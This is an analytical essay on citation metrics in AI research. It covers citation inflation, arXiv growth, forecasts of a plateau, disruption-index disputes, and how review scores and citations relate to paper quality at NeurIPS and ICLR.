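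Raw citation counts are the better guide to how much people use a piece of work, while counts corrected for inflation are better for comparing researchers from different periods. A method cited by 2,000 of 200,000 papers has the same standing as one cited by 1,000 of 100,000, but it has been useful to about twice as many authors. Among 551 biologists and physicists, Pan and colleagues found that the correction raised total citations by 31% on average and the h-index by only 8%, with older researchers gaining most.

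### Research that companies don't publish

A study that a company doesn't publish adds nothing to the publication count and gives no citations to earlier work. In 2024 industry wrote 11.5% of AI publications, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 it produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI listed as notable, while universities produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. For several of the largest models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies no longer disclose the amount of training data or the training time.

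These figures don't measure unpublished research directly. Epoch AI picks its models by hand, and a model is a product as well as a piece of research. Still, a sector that builds nearly all the leading systems and writes about a ninth of the papers probably does a lot of work that it never publishes. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* and found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning, though not in every other branch of AI.

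Companies that withhold papers could visibly flatten a famous researcher's citation curve, but in the invented example this explains only a small part of the gap between citations and references. Suppose that in the later year industry publishes 23,000 of the 200,000 papers (11.5%) and withholds another 23,000. Publishing the withheld papers would bring the researcher about 11,000 more citations, for a total of 107,000. Citations would then have risen by 19% instead of 7%, still far short of the 2.7-fold growth in references. A single move towards secrecy would also lower the curve only once, after which it would rise again. To keep citations flat for years, companies would have to withhold a larger and larger share of their work.

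Secrecy is a much bigger problem when paper counts are used to measure research activity. If companies doubled their research in a year but published none of the increase, the AI Index figures could still show modest growth.

### More papers, less work in each

AI writing tools increase the number of papers faster than the amount of research. Boboris explains that people used to be able to write papers only so fast, and that arXiv's volunteer moderators had to step in only when someone went far beyond that limit. In September 2026, submissions to arXiv generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who split one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told him that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers. CERN Courier (2026)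 reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension.

Splitting a study into several papers raises the citation counts of the work it cites. A paper with 40 references, two of them to Hinton's work, gives him two citations. If its authors publish the same study as three papers with the same reference list, he gets six. His citation share stays at 5% and his total triples, although nobody has done any more research. Papers that take little work should therefore raise a famous researcher's citation count, as long as their reference lists resemble those of other papers. This could explain some of the small rise in Hinton's citations in 2025, though his yearly totals aren't enough to tell.

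Avasthi objects to treating the extra papers as a problem in itself. She argues that AI tools and laboratory automation let people get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. If she is right, some of the 40% growth on arXiv is real research. The submission figures don't show how much is research and how much is padding, and moderators and authors disagree about individual papers.

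The October limit makes arXiv a less reliable measure of the field's growth. Rejected papers count towards a submitter's limit of two, and Avasthi complains that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on moderators' time. If arXiv submissions level off in 2027, the curve could look much like Hinton's citation curve, and the limit alone could be the cause.

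## Can citation data show that a field is running out of new ideas?

Even if one researcher's flat citation curve is poor evidence that a field has stopped growing, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that every field must stop eventually. He found that science had grown exponentially for about three centuries, with the number of scientists doubling every 10 to 15 years, much faster than the population. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and the population every 50, the proportion of people who are scientists rises 128-fold in 150 years. A country that began with one scientist per hundred people would then need more scientists than it had inhabitants. Price concluded that growth had to level off, turning the exponential curve into an S-shaped one.

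### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N0) / N0) e^(−rt))

N0 is the size at the start, r is the early growth rate, t is time and K is the ceiling. While N is small compared with K, growth is almost exponential. It is fastest when N reaches half of K, and then it slows towards zero.

The ceiling has hardly any effect on the early part of the curve. In the table, every curve starts at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5, and only the ceiling differs.

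| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 16 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

At time 4, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are about 6% apart, a gap that a single unusual year could hide. At time 12, the curve with the higher ceiling is 3.6 times as high as the other. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by only 4.6 units of time, from 9.2 to 13.8.

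An S-curve fitted to citation counts gives a good estimate of the ceiling only after growth has slowed, and by then a temporary pause can look like the ceiling. Hinton's yearly citations stayed between 103,000 and 110,000 from 2022 to 2024. Someone fitting an S-curve in 2024 would probably have put the ceiling near 110,000, but in 2025 he received almost 117,000.

### A forecast of AI's plateau

Price also expected new S-curves to start as old ones flattened. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) used this idea to forecast the growth of AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* Their model sums several logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and speed. They fitted it to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and found that the deep learning wave was growing fastest around 2024. They expect this wave to plateau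 between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that the singularity, a hypothetical point at which superintelligent AI sets off runaway progress, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The model accounts for 99.96% of the variation in the past data, but a log-periodic power law, a very different formula best known from research on financial bubbles, accounts for 99.95%. A cumulative count can only rise, so many smooth curves will follow it closely, and a good fit is weak evidence about what comes next.

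Jin and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. The curve has a ceiling of 388,933 papers and a midpoint late in 2024. We can use these values to calculate how many new papers the curve implies for each year. We can then compare their growth with growth in the number of papers accepted by five leading AI conferences, as counted by Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*.

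| Year | New arXiv papers implied by the forecast | Growth | Papers accepted at five conferences | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27,200 | 15% | 12,121 | 39% |
| 2024 | 29,900 | 10% | 14,399 | 19% |
| 2025 | 31,300 | 5% | 19,800 | 38% |
| 2026 | 31,100 | −1% | – | – |

The forecast was that growth in new papers would stop by 2026. But growth at the conferences sped up in 2025, and total arXiv submissions were also rising sharply.

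The forecast did worst on language research. The curve for arXiv's computation and language category has its midpoint in 2022 and implies about 4,000 new papers in 2023 and 3,100 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban found 944 papers with a language-model keyword at the five conferences in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Some of those belong in other arXiv categories, but the 2025 conference papers alone outnumber the forecast for the whole category.

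Nobody can check the predicted date of the plateau until the 2030s, but the reasoning behind it already looks weak. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. If growth is still speeding up after the supposed midpoint, the midpoint was placed too early and the ceiling too low. This is a rough test, because AI writing tools account for some of the growth in papers.

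The data ended in 2023, just as research on language models was taking off. Khanbayov and Kurban find that many AI topics stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years, although some, such as reinforcement learning, grow smoothly. They tried to predict surges with four warning signs, which they set using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested on data from 2023 to 2025. They flagged 63% of the topics that surged. But only 27% of the topics they flagged surged, which is twice the 13.5% rate among all topics.

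### Do breakthroughs use up ideas?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues looked at the content of papers as well as their number. They argue that people make breakthroughs by recombining existing ideas, so if nearly everyone in a field adopts the latest winning approach, few other ideas remain from which to build its successor. They tested this on 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers from OpenAlex, published between 1990 and 2025.

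They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, meaning words common in that abstract but rare elsewhere. Then they measured how unequally authors used the keywords each year with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a single keyword accounts for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and rose to 0.33 over the next eight years. The rise also appeared when they used five or fifteen keywords per paper.

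Suppose a field has four keywords and 40 papers, each using one of them. If the keywords appear 6, 6, 10 and 18 times, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. If they appear 5, 5, 9 and 21 times, it is about 0.33. The most popular keyword's share has risen from 45% of the papers to 53%, which is a real change, but nearly half the papers still use other keywords.

Citations became more unequal too, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and then falling slightly. Lu and colleagues also report that AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Stanford HAI, which also uses OpenAlex, put the share at 40.9% in 2024, so the estimate depends heavily on which topics count as AI.

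### Who moves into AI?

Lu and colleagues labelled 3.7 million authors each year as working mainly on AI, systems or theory. They found 918,862 changes of label, 53.8% of which were moves into AI. The other 46.2% include all the moves out of AI, so AI's net gain from switching could be anywhere from about 70,000 to 494,000 moves. The net gain was positive in every year they studied.

They find that the probability of moving into AI is highest at age 31.8, counting age from a researcher's first publication. Somebody who first published at 25 would reach that peak at about 57, which is late in a career, although they describe the typical switcher as mid-career.

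They also analysed 73,089 peer reviews and found that reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. They suggest that large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers and that reviewers increasingly receive papers outside their expertise. The mix of conferences also changed a lot, since only the International Conference on Learning Representations has reviews from before 2021 in their list.

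### Counting ideas as nouns

The claim that a field is running out of ideas depends on a count of ideas, and Lu and colleagues count each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time it becomes stable, and dead after three consecutive years without being stable. The active ideas in any year are those that have been stable by then and are not dead.

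The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, and fell after each jump. Each time, the number of active ideas rose along a logistic curve towards a higher ceiling, but then dropped below the curve instead of levelling off. This drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough makes room for more ideas, but the field then exhausts them faster.

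The AlexNet and Transformer papers each rose to a peak share of citations, and then their shares fell. This supports the explanation that Hinton's citations plateaued because his share fell while the total grew.

The evidence for the cycles themselves is weak. To describe the drop, Lu and colleagues multiply the logistic curve by an exponential decay that starts in a chosen year. They fit the resulting formula, which has six adjustable numbers, separately to the years before 2012, the years from 2012 to 2017, and the years since. The middle period has only about six yearly counts, so the formula can follow almost any pattern in them, and a close fit there hardly tests the theory.

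The last few years are also uncertain because of how stability is defined. An idea can count as stable in 2024 only if enough papers use it in 2025, and the database copy dates from December 2025, when some of that year's papers were probably still missing. Missing papers are most likely to push rare words below the ten-paper threshold, and many new ideas are rare words. The number of active ideas could therefore bend downwards even if nothing had changed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period after 2022 is "too thin for a definitive claim".

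Nouns are also an imperfect measure of ideas. "Attention", "token" and "agent" were familiar words in computer science well before 2017, so the new ideas that researchers attached to them didn't count as new. A fashionable product name can count as an idea if enough papers mention it. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with noun phrases, which should catch some new combinations of old words, so the results don't depend entirely on single nouns. But a phrase that appears in ten papers still may not represent a good or distinct idea.

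Lu and colleagues found similar cycles in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins. The number of new ideas rose and fell around cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging molecules at very low temperatures, and then around AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold brought fewer new ideas than the microscopy, but the stock of active ideas grew strongly because researchers returned to problems they had almost abandoned. The number of new ideas began rising again in 2024, and Lu and colleagues speculate that generative AI is the reason. AI seems to have widened the choice of problems in this field.

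### The disruption index

The disruption index uses citations to estimate whether a paper replaced the work it built on. It compares three groups of later papers, usually from the five years after publication:

index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite the new paper and at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the new paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later papers cite the new paper instead of its sources, so it is disruptive. A negative score means that later papers usually cite it together with its sources, so it is consolidating. Some invented cases show how the index behaves.

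| Paper | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Consolidating | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Disruptive, but with one famous source | 5 | 1 | 34 | 0.1 |
| No recorded references | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index famous with a 2023 article in *Nature*. Their preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), gave James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a score of 0.62 because it made earlier models of DNA obsolete. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating the structure of electrons scored −0.22 because it made the theorems it used more valuable. Both papers led to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

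Across 25 million papers, the average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The vocabulary of titles also became less varied. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance".

But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant from year to year. Average disruptiveness can fall because people publish many more consolidating papers, even if they make as many breakthroughs as before. The data also end in 2010, two years before AlexNet, so they can't show whether deep learning is running out of ideas.

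### Missing references

The best-known criticism rests on the fourth row of the table. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as someone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from Park and colleagues' charts of the distribution, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared.

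They replicated the analysis in SciSciNet, an open database, where 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. They looked up the original documents for 100 of these papers and found references in 93. Records without references are more common for older papers, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the open database was badly flawed. They classified 20% of the records they could match as non-research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the source for the *Nature* article, and 45 of those had their references there. Park and colleagues also found that the decline persisted when they excluded papers that lack references.

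When Park and colleagues used a statistical control that Holst and colleagues had proposed for missing references, the average index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They point out that this is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). However, it is only about a fifth of the raw falls they first reported for the social and physical sciences. Holst and colleagues therefore seem right that papers without references produced much of the original drop, but Park and colleagues have good evidence that a smaller decline remains.

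### Longer reference lists

The third row of the table shows how citation inflation lowers the index. The paper in that row has as many citations as the disruptive one in the first row, but it cites a famous source. Many unrelated papers also cite that source, which makes R much larger. Longer reference lists are more likely to include a famous paper. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* reports that the average list grew from 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. In its simulations without citation inflation, the distribution of scores stayed stable over time.

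Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with online-only ones that differed mainly in being longer, and the results supported the same explanation. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for reference lists and other factors. Disruptiveness rose slightly from 2005 to 2015, but they considered the changes over time too small to matter. They also warn against ranking papers by percentile, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper far up or down the ranking. Park and colleagues rely partly on percentiles when they describe the remaining decline as large.

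Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, answer that the 1995 to 2015 sample begins after the steepest part of the decline. The sample also leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may exclude some of the most disruptive work. Of the 105 studies they collected, the large majority report a decline. Some of these studies don't use citations, including those of car models, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five co-authors, so the inventory is not neutral, though it includes studies that disagree with them.

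The studies of AI in the inventory have conflicting results. One, covering 646,100 papers, found that disruptiveness fell until 2014 and then rose sharply as deep learning took over. Another, based on the text of papers by AI researchers from 1961 to 2023, found a decline, as did a study of AI patents over the two decades to 2020. A rise after 2014 is plausible, because researchers who adopted deep networks had less reason to cite the methods those networks replaced. The index probably detects a change of that size, but it is much less reliable for judging whether the average paper in 2020 was slightly less original than the average paper in 2010.

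### Do large fields get stuck on their classics?

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans proposed that growth itself might slow a field down, because when a field publishes more papers than anyone can read, people fall back on the well-known works that everyone else cites. Using about 90 million papers, they found that the most-cited papers were more likely to keep their places the next year in large fields than in small ones, and that new papers in large fields were less likely ever to join them. The share of disruptive papers dropped from about 49% to 13% as fields grew.

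Fields usually grow as they age, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out time as the real cause. A small new field may try many approaches until its members settle on a productive one, and that success may then attract more people. In that case, the entrenched classics help cause the growth instead of resulting from it. Wu and colleagues summarise a study of 175 fields on arXiv that fits this account, in which disruption is highest when a field is new and fades as it matures.

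Deep learning only partly fits the pattern. AlexNet lost its share of citations as the field grew, when it should have kept that share if the field had become stuck on its classics. Older networks for handling text likewise lost share to the Transformer. The rise in citation inequality up to its peak suggests that a few papers do get more of the attention, but they aren't always the same papers. The 2026 paper on exhaustion isn't wholly independent support for Evans's earlier argument, because he is also one of its co-authors.

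### Better models from a narrower literature

All these studies measure publications, which are only an indirect guide to how fast AI is improving. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the pace of research inside one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. If research at a leading company is speeding up, a shortage of ideas isn't yet holding that company back, even if published work is becoming less varied. But we can't tell from one company's pace how the rest of the field is doing.

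A field can progress rapidly for at least several years while its literature narrows. Keyword inequality has risen throughout the years since 2017, but in that time researchers also went from the Transformer to large language models, which Lu and colleagues describe as more capable than earlier designs. The concentration may even help, because thousands of people refining similar systems can reuse one another's tools and results. Some of the relevant ideas may also never reach the literature, since companies don't publish all their research.

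Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on one approach can be efficient, but they worry about what will be left when it stops working. Neural networks are the best example of this risk, because they survived for decades as a minority interest. Hinton's citations were flat in the 1990s, so a funder who relied on citation growth would have had little reason to support him. If researchers had abandoned such work, the loss would have become visible only after 2012, and then only to someone who could imagine what AlexNet would have done.

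Models can improve quickly on the current approach while the alternatives to it disappear, so rapid progress today can't settle whether the field is running out of new ideas. The theory that it is would look weaker if researchers replaced the Transformer with something better while keyword inequality was still high, and stronger if progress stalled for years, inside companies as well as in published work, with no successor ready.

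## Do better papers get more citations?

Evaluators also use citation totals to judge quality. Italy's national research assessment, for example, used to automatically rate an article as high quality if the article and its journal both had enough citations. A rule like that makes sense only if better papers get more citations.

Evaluators usually judge research by its rigour (sound methods and evidence that supports the claims), its originality, and its significance to other researchers or to society. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) take a similar definition from Langfeldt and colleagues in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* and add, citing Aksnes and colleagues, that citations best reflect influence on other researchers. Counts may therefore undervalue work whose main strength is rigour, originality or usefulness to society.

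Impact is the effect a paper has after publication, so it is only one part of quality. Popularity is the attention a paper gets, whether or not anyone builds on it. The fraudulent article linking the MMR vaccine to autism is an extreme example of a highly cited paper that is not good research.

### The case for citation counts

Citation counts are cheaper to collect than expert reviews. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) uses expert review to grade university research, and its results help decide how about £2 billion of funding is distributed each year. The 2014 round cost an estimated £240 million. In the 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts graded 185,594 pieces of work. Every piece had two assessors, so each expert graded about 370 in roughly a year. A database query can supply citation counts for most of the same work.

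Citation counts also exist for papers that no panel will ever grade, and they pool the choices of many more readers. A conference paper usually has three or four reviewers, while 500 citations reflect 500 decisions to mention it. Some researchers will have cited it for poor reasons, but van Raan argued in 2004 that such imperfections tend to average out over a large collection of papers.

Citation averages for whole departments agree well with expert opinion. Thelwall and colleagues list earlier studies with correlations of 0.9 for UK psychology departments and 0.8 for physics in Italian institutions. A correlation of 0 means two quantities are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Averaging removes much of the noise in both measures, though, so the correlation can be high for departments even when it is low for individual articles.

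### 87,739 articles from the UK

Thelwall and colleagues could compare individual articles because the REF's organisers gave them provisional 2021 grades, which the team later had to delete for legal reasons. Two experts had scored each article independently before agreeing on a grade, from 1* ("recognised nationally") to 4* ("world-leading"). The team kept only articles published from 2014 to 2018, so that each had at least two years to collect citations, and matched 87,739 of them to Scopus.

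They adjusted the citation counts for field and year:

adjusted score = ln(1 + citations) / average of ln(1 + citations) in the same field and year

The logarithm stops a few very highly cited articles from dominating the average. If the average logarithm in a field is 2, an article with 20 citations scores ln(21) / 2, or about 1.5, which is above the world average of 1.

The correlation between adjusted citations and grades was positive in all 34 subjects, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in medicine, biology, physics and chemistry, and lowest in the arts and humanities. Mathematics was in between, at 0.35. The study covers only journal articles, so its computer science result leaves out the conference papers that make up most of the machine learning literature.

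Even a very high citation count did not guarantee the top grade, 4*. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 most-cited articles in each of 34 subjects, and no subject had all 25 graded 4*. In most subjects these articles averaged below 3.5, so an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to fall short of 4*.

The true correlations could be somewhat higher or lower. In 11 of the 34 subjects, assessors who disagreed could consult citation data, which may have raised the correlation slightly. But researchers submitted what they considered their best work, and 84% of it received one of the top two grades. This narrow range of grades would lower the correlation. Assessors also had 370 pieces each to grade, so they probably made mistakes, which would lower it further.

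### Choosing between two papers

If the correlation between quality and citations is 0.3, the more cited of two papers in the same field is the better one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a paper picked by tossing a coin. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, and it assumes that quality and the logarithm of citations both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Chance that the more-cited paper is better |
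|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A bigger gap in citations between two papers makes it only somewhat easier to tell which is better. If the correlation between citations and quality is 0.3, a paper in the top 2% for citations is better than a paper with average citations only about two times in three.

Groups of papers are much easier to compare than single papers, as van Raan argued. If one paper's citation score is half a standard deviation above another's, it has a 54% chance of being the better paper. If the average score of 50 papers is half a standard deviation above the average of another 50, the first group has a 78% chance of being better on average, and with 200 papers in each group the chance is 94%. These figures hold only if the errors in the scores are independent. Nearly all the papers in a group on a fashionable topic may have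 more citations than their quality warrants, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error.

### One conference, two committees

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the selection of papers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested how far expert judgement can be trusted by sending about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that both committees reviewed.

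| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, and each accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, the overlap would have been roughly a quarter. Because the sample is small, Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the actual overlap at 38% to 64%. They also estimated that, after correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, half of the variation in scores came from individual reviewers' own opinions.

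NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random choice. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. The committees agreed least about which papers deserved talks, with one picking 29 and the other 25, but only 3 on both lists.

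### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 2014 submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared in other venues, and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

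Later studies mostly use data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared review scores with citations per day, and *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithm of citations per month.

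| Papers | Correlation between scores and citations |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected and traced | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020, all submissions | 0.46 |
| ICLR 2020, accepted as posters | 0.17 |
| ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020, longer talks (48 papers) | −0.01 |
| ICLR 2018 to 2023, accepted, by year | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| NeurIPS 2021 to 2023, accepted, by year | 0.09 to 0.10 |

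Review scores partly predict how many citations rejected papers get. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compared ways a funder seeking citations could have chosen among 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery. It also beat choosing papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer, by almost 8 percentile points when the number of funded papers was a tenth of the number accepted. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026), narrowly rejected ICLR papers had a median of about 9 citations, while clearly rejected ones had about 5.

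*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It ranks the 1,000 most cited of 2,365 papers that had been rejected and later appeared elsewhere. The top 100 averaged 214 citations and a review rating of 5.32, and the bottom 100 averaged 6 citations and a rating of 5.06. The paper nonetheless reports a correlation of 0.49 between ratings and citations in this group, which is hard to reconcile with such a small difference in average rating.

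### Why accepted papers show a weaker link

Looking only at accepted papers weakens any correlation between scores and citations, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball but predicts little about which professionals score the most points, because nearly all of them are tall. Wang cites the same objection to studies that test grant reviewers using only funded projects.

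If scores and citations both follow bell curves, have a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and a conference accepts the quarter with the highest scores, selection lowers the correlation to about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.05 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. Their result for rejected papers matches the estimate, while their result for accepted papers is about two standard errors below it. Selection therefore explains much of the contrast between the two groups, though perhaps not all of it.

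Given ICLR's overall correlation of 0.46 between review scores and citations, we would expect correlations of about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones, but Tran and colleagues found 0.17 and 0.22. They argue that acceptance itself brings citations by making a paper more visible, which would raise the overall correlation without making scores any better at ranking papers within each group. The committee chairs who make the final decisions may also notice merits that the scores don't reflect, which would have the same effect.

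### Do prize-winning papers get more citations?

Awards are another expert judgement that can be compared with citations. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares 74 best-paper winners from ten leading AI conferences with other papers from the same conferences and years. Winning had a correlation of 0.348 with a citation-based measure of impact. For test-of-time awards, which conferences give to papers years after publication, the correlation was 0.639. Unlike best-paper committees, test-of-time committees can already see a paper's influence, and probably its citation count, so the higher correlation is not independent evidence that citations track quality.

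Award committees also notice something that citation counts don't capture. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) draws on 1,773 awards from 1996 to 2025. Among papers matched on citations, the text of the papers could be used to identify the winners modestly better than chance, with a score of 0.603.

### Are the reviewers wrong, or the citations?

A weak correlation could come from a problem with either measure. Noise in the reviews is one possible cause. In 2014 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, so either committee's scores could have a correlation of at most about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with anything else. Noise of that size would reduce a true correlation of 0.4 to about 0.3, but not to nearly zero.

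Reviews have become noisier since. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgements of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. With about three reviews per paper, a correlation of 0.19 puts the ceiling at roughly 0.65. In their simulation, a second set of reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers the first set accepted, compared with 32% if papers were chosen at random. At least until 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but their disagreement mattered more because papers' scores had moved closer together as clearly high ratings became rarer.

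Citations are an imperfect measure too. Hoepner and colleagues found that the correlation at ICLR 2023 became stronger within some research topics and disappeared within others, and they suggest that a topic's popularity affects citations regardless of a paper's quality. The choice of database also matters. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) first reported a correlation of 0.189 between human review scores and citations. The link was much stronger when it used Semantic Scholar counts instead, and the ten best-reviewed of the 126 papers included 5 of the 13 most cited, compared with about one expected by chance.

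Reviewers and citing authors may also be judging different things. NeurIPS asked its 2014 reviewers to rate likely impact separately from quality, and warned them that a technically strong paper may lead to little further work while a flawed one may open a new direction. Among accepted papers, the impact rating had a correlation of 0.16 with citations and predicted them better than the quality score did. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which later authors may also find easier to use and cite.

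Huang found no relation between ICLR review scores and a measure of how much a paper redirected later research, and suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit. But the measure uses only citations among ICLR submissions and leaves out the many rejected papers that never reappeared, so it is a limited test of long-run influence.

A bias that affects both measures could even make the correlation too high. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) compared borderline ICLR papers with equal review scores. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often, and the gap was almost entirely among papers whose authors were identifiable from a preprint. Prestige probably brings citations too, so acceptance and citations would agree partly because of it. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that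 the disadvantaged papers had to be better to be accepted, but they consider every available measure of quality, including citations, open to challenge.

### Asking the authors

Authors know their own papers better than reviewers do. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers with several submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank them, and counted citations over the following 16 months. Papers ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, and 7 had been rejected by the conference.

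Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. The evidence is good for rejected papers. Those that their authors ranked first averaged 12.4 citations and those ranked last averaged 6.4, while those with the highest and lowest review scores averaged 10.0 and 9.2.

For accepted papers, the conclusion that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but which had a lower review score than their other submissions. Top papers averaged 13.5 more citations than bottom papers when ranked by their authors, and 7.9 more when ranked by review score. If each average covers all 280 authors in that comparison, removing this paper changes the gaps to about 10 and 11, and the authors' advantage disappears. Authors may also promote their favourites more, although the result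 held after Su and colleagues allowed for early preprints and self-citations.

Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when co-authors who had submitted several NeurIPS papers together ranked them by scientific contribution, they disagreed about a third of the time on which of two papers was better. These co-authors knew the work thoroughly and did not have to predict its citations. Since even they often disagree, we should not expect citations, reviews or any other single measure to correlate very highly with quality.

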